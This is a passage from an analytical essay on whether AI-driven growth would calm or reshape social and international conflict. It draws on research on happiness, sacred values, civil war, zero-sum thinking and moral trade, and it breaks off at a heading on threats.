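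The most recent challenge to the paradox is that someone who rates their life at seven out of ten today may have higher standards than someone who gave the same answer in 1975. The Financial Times' *The shrinking arguments for degrowth* (2026) reports research that adjusts for this using people's statements about whether they are doing better than in the past. After the adjustment, life satisfaction continued to rise with GDP per person even in countries as rich as the United States. O'Connor, writing in August 2026, still calls the paradox controversial and often misunderstood.

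Researchers who study individuals also disagree about where the benefit of money stops. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010, from a survey of more than 450,000 Americans, that day-to-day emotional well-being stopped improving at a household income of about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising, and *Income and emotional well-being* (2024) puts the plateau at around $200,000. In any case, how people rate their lives overall keeps rising with income. But richer people in such surveys have more money and a higher rank, so the results can't show what would happen if everyone became richer together.

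The adjusted figures may matter less for conflict than the change in people's standards that they correct for. If standards rise with incomes, people can be better off than their grandparents and still make demands their grandparents would have thought extravagant. An AI boom could therefore make nearly everyone happier without reducing their demands.

### Outgrowing rivals without a fight

Growth is most likely to make competition for a fixed good more dangerous when that good is power over other people. One country can dominate another only if the other is weaker, and explosive growth might create that gap without a war. Tom Davidson explains how this could happen in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative analysis for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

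When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson considers what happens if the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy, as in the stricter models of explosive growth. If each economy follows the same rule and they don't trade or share technology, output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose that one bloc of countries starts at 60 and another at 40, and that k is 0.001, so they begin by growing at 6% and 4% a year. After fifteen years the larger bloc produces 600 and the smaller 100. Eighteen months later the figures are 6,000 and 118. The larger bloc's share of world output has risen from 60% to 98%, although the smaller one is almost three times as rich as when it began. (Two months after that, the formula gives an infinite output.)

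This counts as a Pareto improvement, since both blocs are richer and neither has attacked the other. But the smaller bloc may have lost its independence, because it could no longer resist the larger one's demands.

Davidson argues that because countries trade, the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of a country. A country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the other three quarters if they traded among themselves, so a leader would need more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. A bloc that stopped trading would suffer at first, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a leader whose economy was doubling every year might accept that loss.

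Copying is a more serious obstacle. The leader has to invent each new technology, while countries behind it can buy, steal or imitate what already exists. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so AI companies would earn most by selling abroad, and much of the new machinery would be built there. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong expects preventing that spread to be easier than Davidson does, because once AI systems do the research, no human employee will know the secrets well enough to leak them.

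A temporary lead in technology could also become a permanent lead in resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and a country that was far ahead when large-scale industry in space became possible might claim most of the rest.

Davidson thinks a single company could conceivably do the same, though this is less likely. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and a way to use it to build factories before rivals caught up. If it built $1 trillion worth of machines that could copy themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson originally expected that soon after AI matched human abilities, machines would take about a year to double, which would be far too slow. Davidson now thinks faster doubling is more plausible.

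The analysis leaves out military responses, such as a preventive attack by a country that foresaw its own decline. The strong defences that Drexler hopes for might protect a country with a third of its neighbour's output, but they seem less likely to protect one with a fiftieth, unless the neighbour has already made a binding commitment.

### Things that people hold sacred

Money can make a dispute worse when people regard what is at stake as sacred, meaning that they refuse to trade it for any material benefit. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* by surveying 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

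Nearly half of the settlers (46%) said that the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Just over half of the students ruled out compromise in the same way over Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes, and about four in five of the refugees did so over the right of return. Ginges and colleagues called these people moral absolutists. The other respondents also opposed compromise but did not rule it out if the benefit were great enough.

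The researchers then randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one set for the settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank and accept a Palestinian state, without taking in any refugees. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third instead had the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which changed nothing material because the basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel.

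Offering money reduced opposition to the deal among respondents who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased anger and support for violence against the deal among absolutists. With the symbolic concession, the odds that an absolutist settler would strongly support a violent response were a quarter of what they were under the basic deal. The odds that absolutist refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack fell by almost half when Israel made a symbolic concession.

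These were answers to hypothetical deals, and people may respond differently to a real one. Laboratory experiments, mostly with American students, had suggested that people will trade away many supposedly sacred values if the price is high enough. The sums in the Israeli and Palestinian surveys were also small by the standards of transformative AI; one deal offered Palestinian families $1,000 a year for ten years. The survey experiments compared offering money with offering none, but did not test whether an enormous sum would have a different effect from a large one.

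But some versions offered much more than cash, promising the settlers or the refugees a life of peace and prosperity, free of the other side's violence. This is close to what optimists hope AI wealth will bring. Absolutists reacted badly to these offers too. In Library of Social Science (2016), Scott Atran describes similar research outside this conflict, among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

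A government that tried to buy peace with AI wealth might therefore win over the people who would have bargained anyway and enrage the rest. Even if the first group were a majority, a few thousand people willing to use violence could wreck the agreement. The government would probably do better to begin with an apology or an act of recognition. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told an interviewer that Israel should apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, "and then we can talk" about the right of return. Atran and Axelrod, who also interviewed leaders on both sides, look for agreements that begin this way in *Reframing Sacred Values*. Money could then help carry out the agreement by paying for new homes and roads, which is easier to accept than payment for giving up a principle.

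A lottery for a holy site would have the same problem as cash, because it treats the site as something either side may lose. Shared use has a better chance, because two congregations can pray on the same hilltop on different days while each still believes the hill is rightfully its own. Sharing fails if either believes the other's presence defiles the place, and growth cannot create a second hill that either would accept.

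## What past growth has done to conflict

The United States, Western Europe and Japan grew quickly for about 25 years after the Second World War, and most of their people shared in the gains. Then growth slowed. The years after the slowdown matter as much as the peace before it, because a slump is a better test than a boom of whether growth has settled a conflict.

### The post-war bargain

The historian Charles Maier (1977), in *The politics of productivity*, traced the post-war peace to an unresolved American dispute over how to run the economy. Businessmen and reformers had fought over this before and during the New Deal of the 1930s, but they agreed on efficiency, because both could favour producing more and condemn wasteful monopolies. After the war, American officials applied the same approach abroad, in their plans for the international monetary system, their dealings with foreign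 trade unions and their occupation of West Germany and Japan. They tried to turn political questions into questions of output and so, in Maier's words, "to adjourn class conflict for a consensus on growth".

Maier thought the approach succeeded because almost two decades of high growth made it seem worthwhile. But American officials also worked to isolate the communist parties and unions that opposed their priorities, so some of the people most likely to reject the bargain had little say in it. We can't tell from this history how much of the calm came from rising incomes and how much from excluding these opponents.

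In *The Crisis in Context*, the German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck (2011) describes a bargain in which organised workers accepted markets and private property in return for a welfare state, free collective bargaining, a government guarantee of full employment and a standard of living that kept rising. After twenty years, people had come to see the yearly rise as a right, so they kept demanding it when growth slowed at the end of the 1960s.

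Streeck argues that governments then kept the peace by handing out resources the economy had not yet produced. At first they tolerated inflation. Suppose unions win wages worth 65% of output while owners set prices that should give them 45%. The claims add up to 110% of output, so prices rise by 10%, and the workers end up with 59% of output and the owners with 41%. Each side gets the money it demanded, but that money buys less than expected. In the 1980s governments borrowed instead, and in the 1990s and 2000s households did. Streeck developed the argument further in *Buying Time* (2014), which, according to a summary quoted by Bengtsson (2025), treats these measures as "stopgaps" that eased the tensions without removing them.

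On Streeck's account, growth deferred the conflict, and when growth faltered, inflation and debt deferred it again. The sequence fits his argument well, but he has no comparison case in which growth continued, and some of the events have other explanations. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which would have pushed up inflation even without conflict between workers and owners.

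Strikes also became much rarer in most rich countries after about 1980, although growth never returned to its post-war pace. Streeck could answer that borrowing kept strikes down. But unions had lost members and some large disputes, so workers may have become too weak to press their claims. That would not have settled the conflict, because the workers would still want the money. Automation could end pay disputes in the same way, by weakening workers.

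### Friedman's case that growth makes people tolerant

The American economist Benjamin Friedman argues in *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006) that when living standards rise for most people, a society tends to become more tolerant, more democratic, more generous to those left behind and more willing to give people opportunities. When living standards stagnate, it tends to go backwards.

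In Friedman's explanation, people compare their income with what they or their families used to have, and with what the people around them have. He assumes that doing well on one comparison makes the other less urgent. Growth can't make everyone better off than everyone else, but it can let everyone live better than before, and people whose lives are improving should mind less when others catch up with them.

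There is a lot of evidence that people make both comparisons. But the theory depends on a link between them that Friedman admits is "simply an assumption". A family whose income has doubled might instead move to a richer street and start comparing itself with its new neighbours.

Friedman draws his historical evidence mainly from the United States, and often from its treatment of immigrants. Americans became hostile to immigrants in the 1880s and 1890s, welcomed them in the early twentieth century, and passed severely discriminatory immigration laws in the 1920s. They reformed those laws after the Second World War. Hostility returned in the 1980s and early 1990s, then faded in the boom that followed. Friedman thinks it would be foolish to believe the economy had nothing to do with these changes, but he doesn't claim it drove every one.

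The largest exception to the theory is the Depression of the 1930s. Friedman concedes in *Economic Growth and the Moral Society* that it opened up American society and strengthened its democracy, although the same slump helped to bring Hitler to power in Germany. The 1920s also fit the theory badly. Friedman lists them among the periods of stagnation or decline, but the American economy as a whole grew fast for most of the decade. Many farmers did not share in that growth, but the theory becomes hard to test if its defenders can reclassify a boom as stagnation whenever people behaved badly during it.

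South Korea had become a democracy after about a quarter of a century of rapid growth, and in 2006 Friedman expected China to move well toward democracy within his listeners' lifetimes if its growth continued. Incomes in China have roughly tripled since then, but the Communist Party has tightened its control. The forecast could still prove correct, but so far China has not moved toward democracy.

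Even where growth and tolerance go together, growth may not be the cause. A review of Friedman's book, published by the American research organisation Equitable Growth, describes "virtuous circles" in which free and tolerant societies also find it easier to grow.

If Friedman is right, an AI boom would calm people only if most of them gained from it. He pointed out that American output had grown by 2.6% a year over five years while the median income failed to keep up with prices, and he expected trouble as a result. By this standard, an economy that grew by 30% a year while wages stayed flat would count as stagnant for anyone who lived on wages.

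The theory also concerns whether incomes are rising, not how high they are. Friedman warns that no society is safe, "no matter how rich it becomes", once most of its citizens stop getting ahead. On this view, growth only postpones conflict, though possibly for a long time. People often compare their lives with their parents' lives at the same age. If AI raised everyone's income severalfold over ten years and growth then stopped, adults could feel that they were getting ahead for perhaps another generation. Their children would grow up just as rich as their parents and would not feel that they were getting ahead.

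### Growth and zero-sum thinking

Economists have since measured something close to what Friedman had in mind, which they call *zero-sum* thinking. It is the belief that one group's gains tend to come at another's expense. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, asked about 20,400 US residents whether this happens between citizens and non-citizens, between countries that trade, between ethnic groups, and between rich and poor. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.21.

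A high score predicts political views that cut across party lines. People with high scores are more likely to want redistribution and affirmative action, and also tighter limits on immigration. High-scoring Republicans support redistribution more than other Republicans do, and high-scoring Democrats worry more about immigration than other Democrats do.

Younger Americans hold more zero-sum views than older ones. Growth could explain this, because incomes in the poorer half of the population rose much faster before 1970 than after. But people might also become less zero-sum as they age. To separate the two explanations, Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which covers many countries that grew at different times. Among 91,029 people, they compared zero-sum views with growth in GDP per person during the first twenty years of each respondent's life. Each additional percentage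 point of annual growth was associated with a zero-sum score 0.0037 lower.

That difference is small at ordinary growth rates. Someone who grew up with 5% annual growth would score about 0.01 lower than someone who grew up with 2%. If the relationship stayed linear up to 30% growth, the difference would be 0.10, or half a standard deviation in the American survey. The data don't justify extrapolating that far, because few respondents grew up with growth anywhere near 30%. A child in an economy growing that fast might also see both parents lose their professions.

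The American survey also asked people to rank their household's income against other families' on a five-step scale, and to do the same for their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents. Each step up from the parents' household to the respondent's was associated with a score 0.022 lower. Steps up in earlier generations had a similar association, while steps down had no clear one.

This result supports optimism about growth less than it might seem to, because the steps measure rank, and growth can't raise everyone's rank. Families that fall don't seem to become more zero-sum, so a society where more families changed places might become less zero-sum on average, but this could happen without growth.

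Growth may also not erase the effects of old injustices. In the full American sample, respondents who reported an enslaved ancestor scored 0.083 higher on zero-sum thinking. Scores were also higher among people whose grandparents grew up in counties where slavery was more common in 1860. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that zero-sum thinking can persist in situations that are no longer zero-sum. A group with good historical reasons to expect exploitation may therefore distrust even an honest promise of shared AI wealth.

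These findings are all correlations, though Chinoy and colleagues checked many of them against other explanations. If growth makes people's thinking less zero-sum, it should make them friendlier to immigrants, as Friedman expects. Contrary to his view, it might also make them less willing to redistribute, because people who don't think the rich gained at their expense have one less reason to tax them. An AI boom could then weaken support for redistribution just as a larger share of income went to owners of capital.

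### Coffee, oil and civil war

Better evidence about cause and effect comes from violence in poorer countries. Researchers can't give growth to some villages and withhold it from others, but changes in world prices come close, because a Colombian village can't influence the price of what it grows. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used these price changes to study the civil war between Colombia's left-wing guerrillas, its government and its right-wing paramilitaries. They compared changes in violence from 1988 to 2005 across more than 950 municipalities, some of which depended heavily on a commodity and some of which didn't.

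Between 1997 and 2003, the price of coffee fell by 68%. In the average coffee-growing municipality, this led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more deaths, relative to areas that grew no coffee. Oil prices had the opposite effect. A 137% rise between 1998 and 2005 led to 14% more paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality.

Coffee employs many more people than oil does. When the price of coffee falls, so do wages and hours of work, and an armed group that offers pay, or even just food and clothing, becomes more attractive. Economists call this the *opportunity cost* effect, because fighters give up whatever they could have earned in peace. A higher oil price does little for wages, but it gives armed groups more to take, both in the tax revenue they extort from local governments and in the oil they steal from pipelines. Dube and Vargas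 call this the *rapacity* effect, and they found that kidnappings of politicians and other leaders rose along with the oil money.

Dube and Vargas (2008) set out the logic in an earlier draft, using a model by the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó. Each worker can either produce something or join a group that steals from those who do. Workers move between the two until both pay equally well. Rearranged, that condition becomes

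x = S / ℓ

where x is the fraction of workers who fight, S is the fraction of output they manage to steal, and ℓ is labour's share of income if everyone worked. The size of the economy doesn't appear. If wages and profits both grew a thousandfold, exactly as many people would fight, because the prize and the wage they give up would have grown together.

In the model, how many workers fight depends heavily on labour's share of income. Additional fighters increase the total stolen, but each adds less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount stolen, S, is 0.06 times the square root of x, the share of workers who fight. With labour's share at 60%, 1% of workers fight. At 30% the figure is 4%, and at 10% it is 36%.

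AI wealth would resemble coffee wealth if AI made ordinary workers more productive and raised their pay. If AI replaced them, it would be more like oil wealth, with large revenues, few employees, and valuable sites that a government can tax and an armed group can threaten. Oil is clearly the better comparison under the forecasts in which labour's share of income approaches zero.

The model is too simple to predict how many people would fight. It contains no police, and it assumes that stealing takes human labour, whereas AI might guard or attack a data centre without soldiers. But it does show a weakness in using equal payments to everyone to keep the peace. A coffee picker who joins a militia loses a wage, while someone who receives a basic income keeps it unless the state finds out and stops the payments. The money might still make people less desperate or less angry, which the model leaves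 out.

The pattern in Colombia also appears elsewhere. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) pooled 46 similar studies from around the world. Price changes had no effect on conflict when averaged over all commodities, but higher farm prices tended to reduce it and higher oil prices increased it. The farm result is less certain, because it is no longer statistically significant under a method that allows the true effect to vary between places. One study the paper cites found that higher banana prices made conflict worse only where large plantations grew the bananas, which again suggests that it matters who earns the money.

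Conflict also depends on how easy a resource is to steal, not only on how many people it employs. Digging gold and diamonds by hand employs many workers, but higher prices for them still increase conflict because they are easy to carry off. The files that make up an AI company's trained model are similarly easy to take. A thief could copy them in hours, though using them takes a great deal of computing power.

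These studies cover short-run price changes, mostly in poor countries with a history of war. In a country with reliable courts and police, people would probably compete for extra wealth through lobbying, lawsuits and elections rather than violence. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil for half a century without a war like Colombia's.

### From wages to values

Growth may also change what people quarrel about. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people give priority to whatever was scarce when they were young and largely keep those priorities for life. People who grew up with war and hunger would care most about order and economic security, while those who grew up in the prosperous decades afterwards would take these more for granted and care more about free speech, self-expression and having a say in decisions.

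Inglehart asked people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He called those who chose the first two "materialists" and those who chose the last two "postmaterialists". In Western Europe in the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one overall and by more than ten to one among the oldest people. Among the youngest adults, the two groups were roughly equal in size.

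The young stayed less materialist than the old through the slump that followed. High inflation in the 1970s pushed people of all ages towards material goals, but they moved back as it eased. This suggests that people who have grown up in security keep some of its effects when growth slows. However, the political scientists Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that the questionnaire is flawed because it mentions prices but not jobs. In a recession with low inflation and high unemployment, respondents could look as if they had stopped caring about money when they were really worried about finding work.

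Political conflict did move in the direction Inglehart expected. An analysis of party manifestos from thirteen Western democracies, which Inglehart and Pippa Norris later used, found that non-economic issues overtook economic ones in the 1980s. Amory Gethin, Clara Martínez-Toledano and Thomas Piketty studied elections in 21 Western democracies from 1948 to 2020 and found that voters with little education and voters with low incomes both used to support the left. Highly educated voters have since moved to the left, while the richest still lean to the right. Income therefore divides party supporters less neatly than it did, and issues such as immigration, the environment and national identity split people who earn the same.

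Past growth seems to have replaced some conflicts with others, rather than resolving or postponing conflict as a whole. It seems to have settled some material conflicts, since hardly anyone in a rich country now riots over the price of bread, and that has held through several recessions. But other conflicts took their place, many of them over values, which are harder to settle with money. Growth may not be the only cause of these changes, because university education, migration and the decline of religion changed politics in the same decades. Material conflict did not disappear either, as many governments discovered when prices jumped after the pandemic.

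Inglehart and Norris themselves came to think that the change in values could reverse. In 2017 they argued that stagnant incomes and insecure work had helped turn many voters towards authoritarian parties. On that view, even this change needs growth that reaches most people.

Young Americans think in more zero-sum terms than their grandparents, even though they grew up in a much richer country. One possible explanation is that the level of income shapes what people want, while its rate of growth shapes how they regard other people's gains. If so, in a country that AI made rich and that then stopped growing, people might quarrel mainly about values, and each group might see the others' progress as its own loss.

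### How people are reacting to AI's gains

Few Americans seem to expect to benefit from AI. In 2024 surveys published in the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 24% of US adults thought AI would benefit them personally and 43% thought it would harm them, while 76% of AI experts expected to benefit. AI has become far more capable since then, and opinions may have changed, but the gap is a bad sign for a peace that depends, as in Hirschman's tunnel, on people's hope that they will gain too.

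On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity and water bills, heavy water use and air pollution.

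The complaints about data centres are mostly that the neighbours bear the burdens while the profits go elsewhere, which makes this a fairly ordinary conflict over distribution. A developer could build its own power supply, recycle its cooling water and pay the town a yearly share of its revenue. If towns that receive such offers still vote no, a lack of compensation was not the main problem. These local votes don't measure national opinion, because campaigners tend to force a ballot where they already have support. They also don't show that people reject AI, since a voter can use a chatbot every day and still not want its servers next door.

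## Values that always ask for more, and trade between them

Some values are *satiable*, meaning that a limited amount of resources can satisfy them almost completely. A person who wants a comfortable house and good health, for example, can have enough of both. Other values are *linear*, meaning that twice the resources is always twice as good. An example is the wish for the universe to contain as many happy lives as possible, which can never be fully satisfied because another galaxy could always hold more lives.

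Linear values are a problem for the hope that growth will end conflict. In the worked example of two parties tempted to grab 90% of a growing total, parties with linear values were still willing to run a 44% risk of failure after the total had grown a thousandfold. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, considers what such values would mean for a very rich world. People might come to share one moral view, or keep different views and trade.

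### Why agreement may thin out

People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought argues that they agree largely because these things help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks that only pleasure ultimately matters and someone who thinks that people should get whatever they want would both build a hospital. But if technology let them redesign a whole life, the first might aim for unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, and the second might find that life nearly worthless. They can work on the same problems for a long time, starting with curable diseases and extreme poverty, before they want opposite things.

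People also have practical reasons to agree, or to seem to agree. Those with unusual moral views can lose friends and business, and sometimes get into trouble with the law. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A group rich enough to supply all its own needs would presumably feel less of this pressure.

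Most people have also done very little moral reflection, so their values may be closer now than they would be after much more of it. Two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction puts them far apart. In Forethought's mathematical model, the walkers move at random, and the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time. On that model, two people who reflected for ten thousand times as long would be expected to end up a hundred times as far apart.

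Over the past two centuries, though, moral views have moved closer together on slavery, democracy and the position of women. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this will continue. If liberal values spread because the societies that held them did better economically, that advantage might disappear once human labour has no economic value. They also cite a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, whose methods they had not checked. It found that Western countries and the rest of the world have grown further apart over the past forty years on matters such as divorce and euthanasia.

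### Where the money goes once people have enough

An optimist can reply that very rich people will become more generous. The marginal utility of spending on oneself diminishes much faster than that of helping others, because there is nearly always someone else to help. After enough growth, even a weakly altruistic person would spend almost everything on others.

A formula from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) shows how this could work. Suppose a person spends x on their own comfort and y on some further aim, and values the result at

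√x + 0.025y

The next dollar of comfort is worth 1/(2√x), which falls below 0.025 once x passes 400. The person therefore spends the first $400 on comfort and everything after that on the other aim. With $1,000 to spend, 60% of the money goes to the other aim. With $10,000 the share is 96%, and with $10 million it is 99.996%.

In the formula, y need not be a charitable aim. In Forethought's example, it is spending on simulated copies of the spender. Growth shifts spending towards whichever want has returns that diminish most slowly, which could as easily be collecting galaxies as helping strangers.

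Today's billionaires offer weak evidence about which it would be. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. But they probably reinvest most of the income, so gifts may make up between 20% and 50% of what they spend. Nobody knows what they or their heirs will do with the rest.

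### Whether AI advisers would bring everyone to one view

If people came to share one view of what is worth doing, their value conflicts would end, however much that view required. AI might help bring this about, because much moral disagreement rests on disagreement about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and an AI that could forecast them reliably might end the dispute. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Nick Bostrom has suggested that philosophers make slow progress because human brains are badly suited to philosophy. If so, minds better suited to it might settle questions that have been open for centuries.

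The case for convergence is strongest if there are moral truths to find, because something other than people's own tastes could then lead very different minds to the same view. That might be the strength of the arguments, or something in a good experience that inclines whoever has it to believe that it is good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill still think general agreement is unlikely, partly because of how people would use AI advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and people may choose AI advisers in the same way. Others may trust the advice but ignore it. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after years of ethical reflection, they would see no reason to favor their partner over a stranger, but still buy the present. Moral truths might also be so alien that few people would want to act on them, and anyone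 afraid of being persuaded could refuse to listen.

If there are no moral truths, people have even less reason to converge on the same values. Two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree which of countless possible experiences was best, with only their own preferences to guide them. A reader of Forethought's newsletter added that different AI systems will give different advice, so each faction might use its own AI to develop its own outlook.

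However, Moorhouse and MacAskill set a very high standard for agreement, because they want to know whether the future will be nearly as good as it could be. By that standard, two people who both value pleasure but favour different experiences would each think the other was wasting most of the universe. Peace requires much less agreement, and AI advisers that settled only the factual disputes would remove many present-day conflicts if people believed them.

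### Moral trade

People who never come to agree may still be able to make a deal. In ordinary trade, people exchange things because their tastes, needs or resources differ. The philosopher Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, points out that they can also trade because their moral views differ. A *moral trade* is an exchange that leaves the world better by the differing moral views of both parties. (Ord's own definition is wider, and includes simply paying someone to become a vegetarian.)

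In one of Ord's examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to relieve poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor for as long as Paul eats no meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for a cause the other cares about much more, and both think the world is better for it.

Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about whose campaigners are better. If Rebecca thinks her side's campaigners are twice as effective, the two gifts together are worth the same to her as $500 for gun rights. She should accept the deal as long as she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more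 than a quarter as much good as a dollar for gun rights.

Neither deal requires anyone to get richer, so in principle a moral trade could continue after growth stops. But the disagreement would remain. Pelc (2025) observes in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that each party would still prefer a world in which everyone shared its beliefs. Trade also depends on people caring about different things, and it gets harder in a polarised country, where opinions on every issue line up with party loyalty.

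Such trades are rare so far. In 2012 a website called Repledge offered to match donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats and send both to charity, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of legal doubts. Trust is the main practical difficulty. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he would not have given up meat anyway. A deposit that Paul loses if he cheats could help keep him to the diet, but no contract can establish what he would otherwise have done. The trade might also lead people who don't care about animals to start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay them to stop.

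Pelc tested whether people would accept deals like Rebecca and Christopher's in two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Large majorities seemed open to such deals, more so over party donations than over abortion. But people with stronger views were less willing, and their main practical concern was whether the other side would keep its word, followed by discomfort at bargaining over principles. The settlers and refugees surveyed by Ginges and colleagues reacted similarly to bargaining over principles. Moral trade may therefore appeal most to people who were already unlikely to fight.

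### Dividing the galaxies

The gains could be much larger if the parties were dividing resources in space. Suppose environmentalists would be 99% satisfied with 1% of the reachable galaxies. Utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, so their satisfaction equals their share. If the two sides fought at even odds and the winner took everything, each would be 50% satisfied on average. If they instead agreed to give the environmentalists 1% and the utilitarians 99%, both would be 99% satisfied. This assumes that neither side minds what the other does with its galaxies.

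The same deal takes more negotiation if each side already owns half. The utilitarians would gain 49 percentage points, but the environmentalists are already more than 99% satisfied, so they have almost nothing to gain. They would want something in return, such as the first choice of galaxies or a guarantee that nobody will ever damage the Earth. The utilitarians could easily grant either and still keep most of their gain.

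Forethought calls such views *resource-compatible* because the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Differences in patience and attitudes to risk also help groups trade. A group that cares mainly about people alive today could take nearby resources at once and leave distant ones to a group that is willing to wait and risk finding aliens there.

Even people whose values seem opposed may both gain from a compromise. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a struggle between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it. If they fight at even odds, each side can expect to get 50% of what it wants. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. If the welfarists removed 60% of the suffering animals, choosing the ones the ecologists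 would miss least, each side might get 60% of what it wants.

Two linear values leave less room for a deal. When the two sides divide resources, whatever one gains the other loses, so their satisfaction always adds up to 100%. They can do better only through a *hybrid good*, something that serves both values at once. Forethought suggests a society whose members are both very happy and very wise, as a compromise between people who care only about happiness and people who care mainly about wisdom. If each side would otherwise get half the galaxies, building this society everywhere is better for both only if each thinks it is more than half as good as its own ideal. At 80%, for example, each side would get 80% instead of the 50% it would get from pursuing its ideal in its own half. They would do better to divide the galaxies if each rated the society at only 40%.

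Two parties can at most double their satisfaction this way. A hundred parties could in theory gain a hundredfold, but only if a single kind of society were nearly ideal by a hundred different standards. Similar values are not always easier to combine. For example, if two religions each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god, no act of worship would satisfy both. Each might find it easier to make a deal with someone who cares mainly about nature.

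A few values would make compromise even harder. Tomasik describes someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this person only a quarter of the value they could get from all of it. Fighting for all of it with an even chance of winning would give them half on average, so they would rather fight. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

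Forethought's 2026 essay describes another way for people with linear values to gain from cooperation. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with copies of themselves or with a flourishing civilisation. Everyone places some value on a flourishing civilisation in any galaxy, but each owner values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much. Acting alone, everyone makes copies. If they all agree to build civilisations instead, each owner gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much apiece, and so is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

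The arrangement is hard to maintain, because each person would most like to keep making copies while everyone else builds civilisations. Governments overcome this problem today through taxes, and Forethought found it surprisingly hard to design a voluntary alternative. The gain also depends on how many people hold power. A single ruler who owned all the galaxies would only make copies, since nobody else would be contributing to the shared project.

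People might also cooperate in blocs. If a nationalist values the good of the nation a hundred times as much as the good of the world, they do better by joining with a billion compatriots to serve the nation than with ten billion people to serve the world. The blocs could remain rivals even if people cooperate within them.

### Bargaining before everyone is rich

People who are easy to satisfy today may become harder to satisfy as they get richer. For example, the person who values comfort and copies at √x + 0.025y might hold a claim to resources in space that will one day pay for a dollar's worth of copies. The claim is worth 0.025 to them. When they have $4 to live on, another dollar of comfort is worth 0.25, so they would sell the claim for ten cents. With $100 they would ask for fifty cents, and with $400 they would want the full dollar.

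An early bargain could therefore satisfy more people than a late one. People who are still poor would get the comfort they want most, and people with linear values would get the distant resources. Forethought adds that people don't yet know which values they would hold after long reflection, so they might agree now to a way of deciding that they would reject once they knew it would go against them.

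But the person who sold the claim for ten cents will get richer too, and will then want the copies. A bargain in which poor people sell what they will want later seems likely to break down as they get richer, so it would only postpone the conflict. The sellers could fairly say that the buyers took advantage of them. It might be safer to give everyone a share of the distant resources and forbid them to sell it until they have enough to live on.

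### Threats

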